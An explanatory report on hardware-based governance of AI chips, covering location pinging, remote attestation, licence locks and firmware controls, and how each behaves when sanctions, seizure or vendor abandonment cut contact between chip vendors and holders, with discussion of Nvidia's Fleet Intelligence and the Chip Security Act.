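# What happens to on-chip governance features when the vendor relationship breaks down

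## What are on-chip governance features, and what do they need after the sale?

On-chip governance features are functions of an AI chip, or of the equipment around it, that let an outside party check or restrict how someone uses the chip. An AI chip here means a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that developers use to train or run AI models. The term "on-chip governance" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Other researchers use the broader term "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which also covers network cards and switches.

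Governments look to chips because chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models can be copied freely, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but this control mostly ends once a chip is exported. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) observed that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export, and that no widely deployed technology kept an unauthorised buyer from using it. On-chip features would extend control to chips after export.

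A control that keeps working after the sale needs someone to sign updates, issue licences, publish lists of compromised keys and replace broken boards. This is usually the vendor, the company that designed the chip and controls its signing keys, updates and support. The holder is whoever has physical possession of the chip, lawfully or not. If vendor and holder lose contact, some features keep working much as before, while others stop reporting or shut the chip down.

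### Firmware, signatures and device keys

Every AI chip runs firmware, low-level software stored on the chip that starts and controls it. Anyone who can change the firmware can change what the chip does, so vendors protect it with digital signatures. A signature scheme uses a matched pair of very large numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign files. Anyone with the public key can then check that a signature was made with that private key and that the file hasn't been altered since. The public key can't produce signatures, so it is safe to share.

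The vendor signs firmware with a private key that it keeps, and the chip holds the matching public key. At start-up the chip checks the firmware's signature, and under a common scheme called Secure Boot it does not start if the check fails.

A device key works the other way around, because the private key belongs to one particular chip and never leaves it, while outsiders have the public key. In the process described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the chip generates the key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key. The chip then takes measurements of itself and signs them with the private key, so the verifier can tell that they came from that chip.

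When contact with the vendor ends, the device key stays in the chip, which can keep signing reports that identify it for as long as it runs. The vendor keeps its own signing key, so the holder has no legitimate way to produce new firmware that the chip will accept.

### Four kinds of feature

Telemetry is operating data that a device or its host computer sends to the vendor. Location reporting is a related feature. In the version that policymakers discuss most, a server in a known place sends the chip a short message, or "ping", and the chip signs its reply with the device key. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. CNAS notes that this can be enough to establish that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact location.

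In remote attestation, a device produces a signed report about its identity and software, and someone elsewhere checks it. The checker compares the report with reference values, which are the vendor's published measurements of approved firmware and drivers. The checker also needs a revocation list, the vendor's record of keys and certificates that should no longer be trusted.

Licence locks make a chip's operation depend on a permission that runs out. CNAS proposed a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. In a related proposal called offline licensing, the chip holds a signed allowance of computing work and slows or stops once it has used it up.

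Firmware controls determine which low-level software a chip will run. They include the signature check at start-up and rollback protection, a one-way record on the device that stops anyone from installing an older version. Firmware can also enforce rules about how chips are used. One proposal would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could not build a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. The exporter could adjust the cap later.

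The table sets out what each feature needs from the vendor once the chip is in somebody else's building.

| Feature | What it needs from the vendor after the sale | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and location reporting | Servers to collect data or send pings; a record of genuine device keys; updates to the reporting software | A regulator or an independent operator could run the servers, given a copy of the key record |
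| Remote attestation | Reference values for each approved version; certificates for device keys; a current revocation list | Anyone with saved copies could check old versions; approval of new versions and news of compromised keys would still come from the vendor |
| Licence locks | A fresh signed licence before the old one runs out | A regulator, or several parties jointly, if the chip already accepts their keys |
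| Firmware controls | Newly signed firmware, including security fixes and changes to any cap | Nobody, unless the vendor hands over its signing key or built the chip to accept a second signer |
| All of the above | Spare parts, repair and the authorisation of replacement parts | Independent repairers and salvaged boards for the parts; authorisation may still need the vendor |

The needs also differ in timing. A licence lock needs regular deliveries from its supplier, and a missed one shows within one licence period. A firmware control needs the vendor only when something has to change, so the vendor's absence might go unnoticed for years. Attestation falls in between, because the saved reference values remain correct for the old firmware but the revocation list becomes more out of date every month.

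Nearly every substitute in the right-hand column depends on a decision that the vendor makes before the break. For example, a regulator can issue licences only to chips that already contain its public key, and adding the key later requires the vendor's signature or some equivalent.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a trusted third party run the servers for location checks to avoid conflicts of interest. The operator would be certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Such an operator might well keep running after a chip company went bankrupt, but it would be of little use to a chip holder under American sanctions because it would depend on the government that imposed them.

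O'Gara and colleagues discuss pods of AI chips that connect only to one another. They note that the failure rate of AI chips in large clusters is "non-negligible", and they list as an open question how to update the set of permitted chips securely when one breaks. In such a pod, someone with the right key has to admit a replacement board before it can connect to the other chips.

### Three kinds of break

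A break is the end of contact between vendor and holder. It can come about through sanctions, seizure or abandonment.

Sanctions can stop a vendor from helping a chip's holder even though it still has the engineers, keys and updates. The law may forbid supplying them, or the company may decide that doing so is too risky. The holder may be an ordinary customer, such as a bank or university, that paid in full.

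After a seizure, such as an army capturing a data centre or a government nationalising one, the holder is hostile and the vendor may want the hardware disabled. Smuggled chips raise much the same problem, although the vendor never dealt with the real holder. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. A smuggler who deceives inspectors in this way will not volunteer for location checks.

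Abandonment is probably more common. The vendor goes bankrupt, drops the product line or loses interest, while the holder may still be willing to prove compliance but have no one to receive the proof. Nvidia provided a mild example on 31 July 2023, when it retired its old licence server for the software that lets several users share one Nvidia GPU. Updates, technical support and downloads ended, but servers that customers had already installed continued to run in read-only mode, and customers could convert them to the successor system. A vendor in liquidation would be unlikely to offer such a transition.

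What the chip does next depends on whether it is designed to fail open or fail closed. A fail-open chip keeps running at full speed when authorisation (such as a current licence) or contact is missing, while a fail-closed chip slows down or stops. Electric door locks are designed in the same two ways. In a power cut, some unlock so that people can get out, and others stay locked to keep thieves out.

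The holder's motive matters as much as the loss of contact. After a seizure, a fail-closed licence lock, which disables the chip when its licence cannot be renewed, does what its designers wanted, provided the holder cannot defeat it. If the vendor has instead abandoned the product, the same lock disables a loyal customer's machines for no policy reason. A fail-open lock, which lets the chip keep running, spares the loyal customer but also leaves a thief with a working chip. Sanctions are harder to classify because governments disagree about whether a sanctioned bank should lose only future purchases or also the equipment it already owns.

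A designer cannot make the chip respond differently depending on why the vendor relationship broke down, because the chip has no access to the reason. It can detect only that a licence has not arrived, whether the cause is a court order, a war, a bankruptcy or a network fault. Designers usually soften the effect of a missing licence with a grace period, during which the device works normally after losing contact with its licence server. This gives honest customers time to fix a fault, but it also lets dishonest customers keep using the device for just as long.

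Motive also determines how robust the feature has to be. With a cooperative holder, remote attestation is mainly a record-keeping problem, in which someone must preserve the reference values and be available to check the reports. With a hostile holder, the outcome depends on who physically possesses the hardware, and the vendor no longer does. CNAS grades settings from minimally to openly adversarial, and a breakdown in the vendor relationship can move an unchanged chip from one end of that scale to the other overnight.

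### What exists, and what has been through a break

Commercial chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features needed for on-chip governance when CNAS surveyed them in January 2024, and Google was remotely verifying the chips in its own data centres. Signed firmware and remote attestation are therefore already deployed, though vendors built them to protect customers from intruders, not to police customers. Telemetry also exists in Fleet Intelligence, a fleet-monitoring tool that Nvidia announced in December 2025. Mandatory location verification is still a proposal, chiefly through the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress.

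Licence locks are already in commercial use. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Nvidia's *Licensing*, a page of technical documentation, describes a lock closer to the governance proposals. It applies to virtual machines, the simulated computers that share a physical GPU. By default, a licensed virtual machine that loses contact with its licence server runs at full capability for seven days, after which its performance degrades until it reacquires a licence. This fail-closed lock is routinely used on data-centre GPUs to collect fees.

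The Chip Security Act would not create a legally required governance lock. Its 2025 text, which the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes in the bill's defence, disclaims any requirement for a kill switch or geofencing. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was still arguing over the milder measures in December 2026, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first backed a set of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

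A search of public reports found no case in which the vendor relationship broke down for an AI chip with a mandatory governance lock. This is expected, since such locks are still at the proposal stage, but it doesn't prove there have been no cases, because a government that had remotely disabled someone's chips might not announce it.

The nearest precedent is Nvidia's departure from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The company stopped sales there on 4 March 2022 and stopped selling and renewing software licences in July, according to Mezha.Media (2022). The licences covered Grid, Nvidia's system for dividing a server's graphics card among several users. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Cease All Russia Operations as Ukraine War Rages On* (2022) reported that by October the company was ending all activity in the country. *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*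 (Andreikovets), citing the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that a cloud-gaming server with two Nvidia cards could now support two players at once, down from eight, and that cloud gaming prices had begun to rise. The same report warned that supercomputers at Sberbank, Yandex and the telecoms operator MTS, which also used Grid, might run into problems.

The Russian companies lost the ability to share each card efficiently, which cut the number of players per card from eight to two. That was a serious loss, but the cards still worked. A governance lock that covered the chip's basic operation would presumably be more disruptive. It would also give the holder a much stronger reason to attack the lock, and a sanctioned state has more to spend on that than a gaming company does.

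Evidence about what happens after a break therefore has to come from similar technologies that have been through one: factory equipment whose makers stopped servicing it, media and software tied to licence servers that later closed, and vehicles and machines that a manufacturer can lock remotely. They depend on their vendors in similar ways, for signed permission, updates, or a technician with the right part. The comparison is weakest on security. Commercial mechanisms are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware, as CNAS says of those on today's chips. The failure of a film or tractor lock is good evidence about locks of similar strength, but weaker evidence about a hardened chip that nobody has yet built.

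## What can location reporting show once the operator stops answering?

Location reporting is the on-chip feature closest to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, and Nvidia has begun to demand a version of it from some customers. It is meant to show when an AI chip has left the place where its seller had permission to send it. The evidence can be strong while the chip's holder cooperates, but once the replies stop, a regulator has only the chip's last confirmed position, and the chip keeps running.

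### How a ping limits distance

A single check in ping-based location verification has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, known as a challenge, and starts a timer. Nobody can predict the number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against its record of genuine device keys.
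4. The server works out the greatest distance that a signal could have covered in the time.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes *t* milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it has covered at most 300*t* kilometres, so the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away.

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of it. The chip can't be on the island of Hainan, in the far south of China, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still. It is probably much closer than 1,500 km, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed and the chip needs time to compute the signature. A cautious regulator would still use 1,500 km, because that limit holds whatever cables and equipment lie in between.

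If the reply takes 20 milliseconds instead, the limit rises to 3,000 km, which is far enough to include Guangzhou. The chip might be there, or it might be close to the server on a congested network, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved. The holder can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. If no reply comes, the check sets no limit on distance.

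The method's main attraction is that a short delay is hard to fake. In an early paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) accepted that delay measurements are much less precise than GPS but judged them harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. IAPS also thought a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap.

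Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from Tech Times. Light takes about a fifth of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, and an indirect cable route can easily add more than that. Pings can therefore show which country a chip is in, at least away from borders, but they can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. Voltgrid News also relayed a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. The reply is signed with a device key, so the result is reliable only if that key is secure.

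CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. It rated pings more robust than other geolocation mechanisms, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video. Overall, CSET was lukewarm about location verification. It expected verification to generate leads and impose costs on smugglers at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but thought the shortcomings had received too little attention.

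### Fleet Intelligence, from maintenance tool to sales condition

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as opt-in software that data centres would install themselves to look after their GPUs. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company stressed that its GPUs contain no kill switches.

The customer installs a small program, the host agent, on each computer that houses GPUs. According to Nvidia's technical introduction to the service, the agent collects data on the host computer, the GPUs and the network links between them, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The data include power use, temperature, utilisation and hardware errors. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the computer's configuration, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

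Fleet Intelligence also runs remote attestation daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For older Hopper chips, including the widely used H100, it offers telemetry without attestation, so there is weaker evidence that a report came from a genuine, unaltered chip.

It is less clear how the tool establishes location. The technical introduction describes "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, and doesn't mention measuring delays. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the system uses communication delay as well as telemetry. The difference matters because a holder can enrol a machine under the wrong address but would find it hard to fake a short delay.

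Fleet Intelligence stopped being purely optional in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region had to register with the service to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced wider changes to its export-control compliance, including a requirement that all neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips to other businesses) outside the United States use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia said that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would continue to check products at customers' sites after shipment.

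The announcement left out the terms that would matter most in a dispute. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date or list of covered chips, and didn't say what would happen to a company that declined. Nvidia also didn't say how many GPUs it has in the field, so outsiders can't tell what share the 100,000 represents.

### When the reports stop

If a neocloud in Southeast Asia runs the agent for a year and then stops reporting, Nvidia's servers receive no more data, but the GPUs keep working as before because the agent only reads from them. The operator loses a free dashboard and some useful fault alerts, which would matter little to anyone with a reason to disappear. Location reporting of this kind is fail-open, and a ping system run by a third party would be too, unless the chip's licence depended on the replies.

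Reporting can also stop because of the vendor. Nvidia runs the service that receives the data, so if sanctions barred it from serving a customer, or if it dropped the product, even a holder willing to report would have nowhere to send the data.

A regulator therefore has to distinguish between several possible explanations for why chips are not reporting. The table shows the pattern expected from each.

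| Cause of silence | Likely pattern | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Many chips at one site stop within days and don't return | A visit to the last known site, or the chips turning up elsewhere |
| Seizure | A whole site stops during a war, raid or nationalisation | News and diplomatic reports, since inspectors probably can't enter |
| Outage | A whole site stops, then most of it comes back | Waiting, or a call to the operator |
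| Retirement or breakdown | Single chips stop, or an old batch stops together | Disposal records or the dead boards |
| Vendor or server failure | Chips at unrelated sites stop at the same moment | The server operator's own logs |

These patterns overlap, because a diverted shipment looks like an outage in the first week, and a smuggler would presumably offer an innocent explanation for as long as anyone accepted it. Some holders also have approved reasons for not reporting. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the Chip Security Act, presents periodic on-site audits as the option for data centres that operate offline. A regulator would have to know in advance which sites operate offline.

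Chips that fall silent for innocent reasons could easily outnumber smuggled ones. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a system covers 100,000 chips. Each month 1% of them fall silent through faults, upgrades and network trouble, and another 200 fall silent because smugglers divert them. The regulator then has 1,200 silent chips to explain, and only one in six was smuggled. Investigators have better odds of finding smuggling if they look at sites instead of single chips, because smugglers tend to move chips in bulk, while broken chips are scattered. Smuggling in small lots would be much harder to detect.

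The last location report also becomes less informative as the silence continues. A chip that responded from Kuala Lumpur in the morning can't be far away by noon, but after two days it could have been flown almost anywhere. The date and place of the last good reply can still help an investigator reconstruct a shipment, but they don't help anyone find the chip now.

A seizure can create the opposite problem. If a government nationalises a data centre and leaves the network connected, every chip will still reply from its approved location even though someone else now controls it. The same weakness exists in peacetime. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a GPU in Singapore that might be running regional services for an American company or might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article is right that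 location alone doesn't identify the user, but it goes too far in dismissing location tracking as unfeasible at scale.

### What a regulator can do about a silent chip

If a chip doesn't reply to a ping, CSET proposes sending an inspector. Pings are cheaper than inspections and scale better, so CSET's design uses them to check the whole fleet and has inspectors follow up on leads.

The Malaysian case that CNAS described shows why location pings and inspections should be used together. An inspection confirmed that the smuggler's 2,400 chips were there on the day. With regular pings, a regulator would have seen all the chips in one building stop reporting soon afterwards, which no regulator would mistake for routine failure. A second visit would then have found empty racks. Investigators would have had a date, a shell company and a reseller to pursue, although this wouldn't have brought the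 chips back.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to do much of this work, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* counts this in favour of location checks, because they would point a small staff towards the suspicious cases. This is reasonable as long as the list of silent chips stays short. A system that produced hundreds of false alarms a month could leave the agency worse off.

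Inspectors also need permission to enter, and after many breakdowns they won't get it. AI Frontiers recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. American officials might persuade India to let them visit the company, but they have no prospect of inspecting a data centre in Russia, or one that a hostile army had captured. Physical inspection works best against dishonest customers in friendly countries, where much of the known smuggling takes place, and does little after a seizure.

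CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and verifying that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times. It names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates. Without such a body, an exporter could say it sold the chip to a reseller, the reseller could say it sold the chip to a neocloud, and nobody would have a duty to notice that the operator had stopped answering. IAPS had likewise recommended combining delay measurements with a central chip registry.

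The choice among the three candidates matters more after the vendor relationship breaks down. A chip designer has the best records while it is in business, but those records could become inaccessible if it went bankrupt or was sold. A government registry would outlast the vendor, but foreign holders under American sanctions would have no reason to keep it up to date.

Much of the current pressure on holders to report location comes from wanting to buy more chips. Martin quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, who said his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. This incentive works well for a growing business but fails for a holder that has already lost access to new chips, because the vendor can then withhold only repairs and updates.

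### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give American location checks a legal basis. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced a House version the same month (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its main provisions.

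The committee's text gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. Newsroom America also lists company attestations and ping-based signals as options, with pings as the toughest.

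The committee's text also requires Commerce to issue a rule, within the same year, under which BIS must be told whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering must be reported too. The original bill seems to have been narrower. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), summarised it as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. A missing reply is hardly credible evidence of any of these, so an exporter could have left it unreported. Under the committee's wording, BIS would learn of an unexplained silence, but the chip would keep working.

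Rehman disclaims legal expertise but raises two objections that seem sound. First, the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. The Malaysian smuggler deceived inspectors in much this way. Second, the deadlines have slipped. The May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism, and the revised one allows a year. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not arrive until four years after enactment. Rehman also points out that the bill permits but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. That record is close to what CSET says a single responsible body would need.

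The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its supporters have been trying since at least July 2026 to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Passage therefore looks likely, but as of 4 December Congress had not yet released the final text, which may differ from the committee's version. Faisal describes the Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce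 could still choose something weaker than pings.

The chip industry has questioned whether the mandate is workable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The quote comes from Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

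Foster is not a neutral source, but other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that working prototypes exist on H100 chips. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The committee's text also requires only feasible techniques and accepts audits, so little of the bill could be infeasible.

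The objection that the technology is "untested" has some merit. Trade associations want it validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, and the Action Fund replies that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. Fleet Intelligence now provides some experience at scale, with more than 100,000 GPUs enrolled. But nearly all of them were enrolled while the service was optional, so they are little evidence of how it would perform with holders who don't want to be located.

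## Can a chip still be verified without its maker's servers?

An AI chip can be only partly verified without its vendor's servers. It can still sign reports about itself, and anyone who kept a copy of the vendor's root certificate can confirm that the signature belongs to a genuine chip. But to interpret the report, a checker also needs to know which firmware the vendor approves and which keys it no longer trusts, and that information goes out of date. Without updates, the checker must either reject chips that are probably sound or accept reports that may be forged.

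### Who does what in an attestation

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, names the roles in attestation in *RFC 9334*. The device that reports on itself is the Attester. A Verifier checks the report, and a Relying Party acts on the result. The Relying Party might be a hospital deciding whether to send patient records to a rented chip, or a regulator deciding whether a data centre has kept to its permit. The manufacturer typically fills two more roles. An Endorser vouches that the device is genuine and measures itself properly, and a Reference Value Provider publishes the reference values.

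Nvidia does both of these jobs for its own chips. It also runs a cloud Verifier and answers queries about revoked certificates. Most of the endorsing is finished when the chip leaves the factory, and another organisation can run a Verifier. But if the relationship with Nvidia broke down, approvals of new firmware and news of leaked keys would still have to come from Nvidia.

RFC 9334 also describes a way to depend less on the manufacturer. A Verifier can store the public keys of particular devices and trust those devices directly. Someone must first confirm each key with the manufacturer or analyse the device's security, so this is much easier to arrange before the vendor relationship breaks down. This approach would suit a bank that wanted to keep checking its own chips. A regulator would probably accept the result only if it had recorded the keys itself.

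### One attestation in six steps

Much of Nvidia's attestation system is proprietary. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how it works on the H100, partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. In outline, a check has six steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random challenge, as in a location ping, and the chip must include it in its report. This step needs nothing from the vendor.
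2. The chip measures itself and signs the result. The report has 64 records, each containing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware. The chip derives the signing key from a secret fused into its silicon and from measurements of its own firmware. This step needs only the chip and its driver.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The chip supplies two of them and the driver supplies three. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. This step needs only the chip, its driver and the stored root certificate.
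4. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain. In normal use this step needs the vendor live.
5. The verifier reads the chip's driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches Nvidia's signed file of reference values for each, and compares them with the measurements. This step needs vendor data, although a saved file will do for a version that Nvidia has already published.
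6. The verifier gives an overall verdict of true or false. A verifier on the customer's own computer can do this alone, while Nvidia's remote service needs the vendor live.

Nvidia's software actually checks the certificates before it requests the report, but each step needs the same things in either order.

The first three steps establish that a genuine Nvidia chip has just signed this report, provided nobody has stolen its key. These steps alone would let an inspector with a saved root certificate and a list of chip identities confirm that the chips in a building were the ones on the export paperwork, even if Nvidia had gone out of business.

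The revocation check is much harder to do without Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate, and the sample answer is valid for 24 hours. The verifier also puts a random number in its query and checks that the reply contains the same number, which, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, stops anyone from replaying an earlier answer. A saved answer of "good" therefore won't satisfy a verifier that requires a matching number.

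Reference values are easier to save because they are signed files that don't change. Nvidia produces them when it builds each driver and firmware release. Nvidia's *Introduction* describes the service as a central store that spares organisations from keeping their own copies. Customers who relied on it for this would have no copies after a break with Nvidia.

A full check can also depend on a second vendor. Nvidia built attestation largely for confidential computing, in which a chip processes data that the machine's operator can't read. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's version needs a processor with a matching feature, such as Intel's or AMD's, and Intel (2026) warns that checking the GPU alone doesn't provide a complete confidential-computing solution. Intel's combined service, Trust Authority, normally checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.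 If Nvidia's service is unavailable, the customer gets an error and no attestation result, even for the Intel processor.

### Nvidia's local verifier still calls Nvidia

Nvidia offers three ways to run the check. In the first, the customer sends the evidence to Nvidia's remote service, which returns a verdict. In the second, a local verifier on the customer's own machine makes the comparison, so the customer doesn't have to request a verdict from Nvidia but still depends on its other services. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's reference-value and revocation services among the key components. Intel's Trust Authority can also use a local verifier for Nvidia chips, but Intel says that it still gets all its reference values and certificate statuses from Nvidia.

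Nvidia's guidance on verifying chips without its servers is inconsistent. Its *Integration Options* recommends local verification for isolated networks and says this option has "zero network dependencies after initial setup", but a comparison on the same page rates the option's network dependency as "Medium". Nvidia's *Configuration Guide* may explain part of the discrepancy. Customers can store reference values in a local folder, but the revocation client in the guide's examples contacts an Nvidia web address.

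The third option, Trust Outpost, is meant for isolated sites. It runs on the customer's premises and caches the reference values and revocation data. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access "requires appropriate agreements with NVIDIA". The customer needs a subscription to download the software and a service key to authenticate with Nvidia's servers, according to Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*. A site could presumably keep using a full cache for some time after a break with Nvidia. But a holder that Nvidia is barred from dealing with couldn't obtain Trust Outpost legitimately, and one that already had it would have no authorised way to refresh the cache.

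Nvidia announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need keys, issued through an Nvidia account, to use its remote verifier, reference-value service and revocation service. The notice also said that requests without a valid key would be slowed down, so it is unclear whether Nvidia meant to refuse them altogether. Either way, the company now has a simple way to cut off or degrade service to a particular customer, as sanctions might require.

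A holder can also lose access without anyone deciding to cut it off. On 5 August 2025, Nvidia changed how software presents its key to the revocation service. Nvidia's *Releases* describes the change as backward-incompatible and says that customers using nvTrust, Nvidia's verification toolkit, need version 2.6.2 or later. A holder who had stopped receiving updates before then would have had an incompatible version. Holders therefore can't rely on an archived verifier to keep using the live services, because Nvidia can change them at any time.

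Nvidia also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity when it provides attestation, according to its privacy notice. A sanctioned company that checked its chips this way would give Nvidia a rough idea of where they were, so it might well prefer not to check them.

### Expiry dates and a closed service

Saved data doesn't all last equally long. The table gives examples from Nvidia's and Intel's documentation and from a customer's exchange with Intel.

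| Item | How long it remains valid |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's answer that a certificate is "good" | 24 hours in Nvidia's sample |
| Intel's downloaded verification data | 30 days, according to a customer citing Intel's guide |
| Certificate for signing Nvidia's revocation answers | Three years in Nvidia's sample, to 31 October 2026 |
| Certificate for signing Intel's record of up-to-date versions | Seven years, to 21 May 2025 |
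| Certificates for Nvidia's reference values | To 17 October 2027 for firmware and 8 December 2027 for the driver, in Intel's sample |
| Certificates identifying an Nvidia chip | To 31 December 9999, in Intel's sample |

Suppose that the server in Intel's sample, which has two Nvidia Blackwell chips, lost contact with Nvidia on 1 January 2027. Its last revocation answer would expire on 2 January. The certificate for its firmware reference values would expire on 17 October, and the one for its driver reference values on 8 December. The chips' own certificates would remain valid for nearly eight thousand years, longer than the chips would last.

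An expired certificate doesn't make the reference values wrong. Expiry limits how long a stolen signing key is useful and forces the vendor to renew its endorsement periodically. A regulator that downloaded the files before the break and stored them securely could reasonably keep using them after the certificates expired. Doing the same with files that the holder supplied later would be harder to justify.

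Vendors sometimes renew certificates close to the deadline. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, a 2025 post on Intel's support forum, Kimura, a developer at Datachain, asked whether Intel would replace its certificate in time. The certificate belonged to the attestation system for SGX and TDX, two Intel features that protect software while it runs on a processor. Datachain strictly enforced expiry dates, so its own attestation system needed a valid certificate. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued a new one that day.

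Intel may have planned the renewal anyway, and Kimura's service wasn't interrupted. But the exchange worked because Intel still had somebody to answer. Kimura also asked which date counts when the certificate expires before the data it signs, and nobody in the thread answered. The answer would matter a good deal after a break with the vendor, because two verifiers with the same saved files could disagree about whether the files were still valid.

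On 2 April 2025, Intel also shut down every version of the attestation service that checked SGX reports under EPID, an older signature scheme. Intel explained that many of the products involved had passed the end of their servicing life, and that newer ones supported only its later scheme. Customers could move to the later scheme or to Trust Authority.

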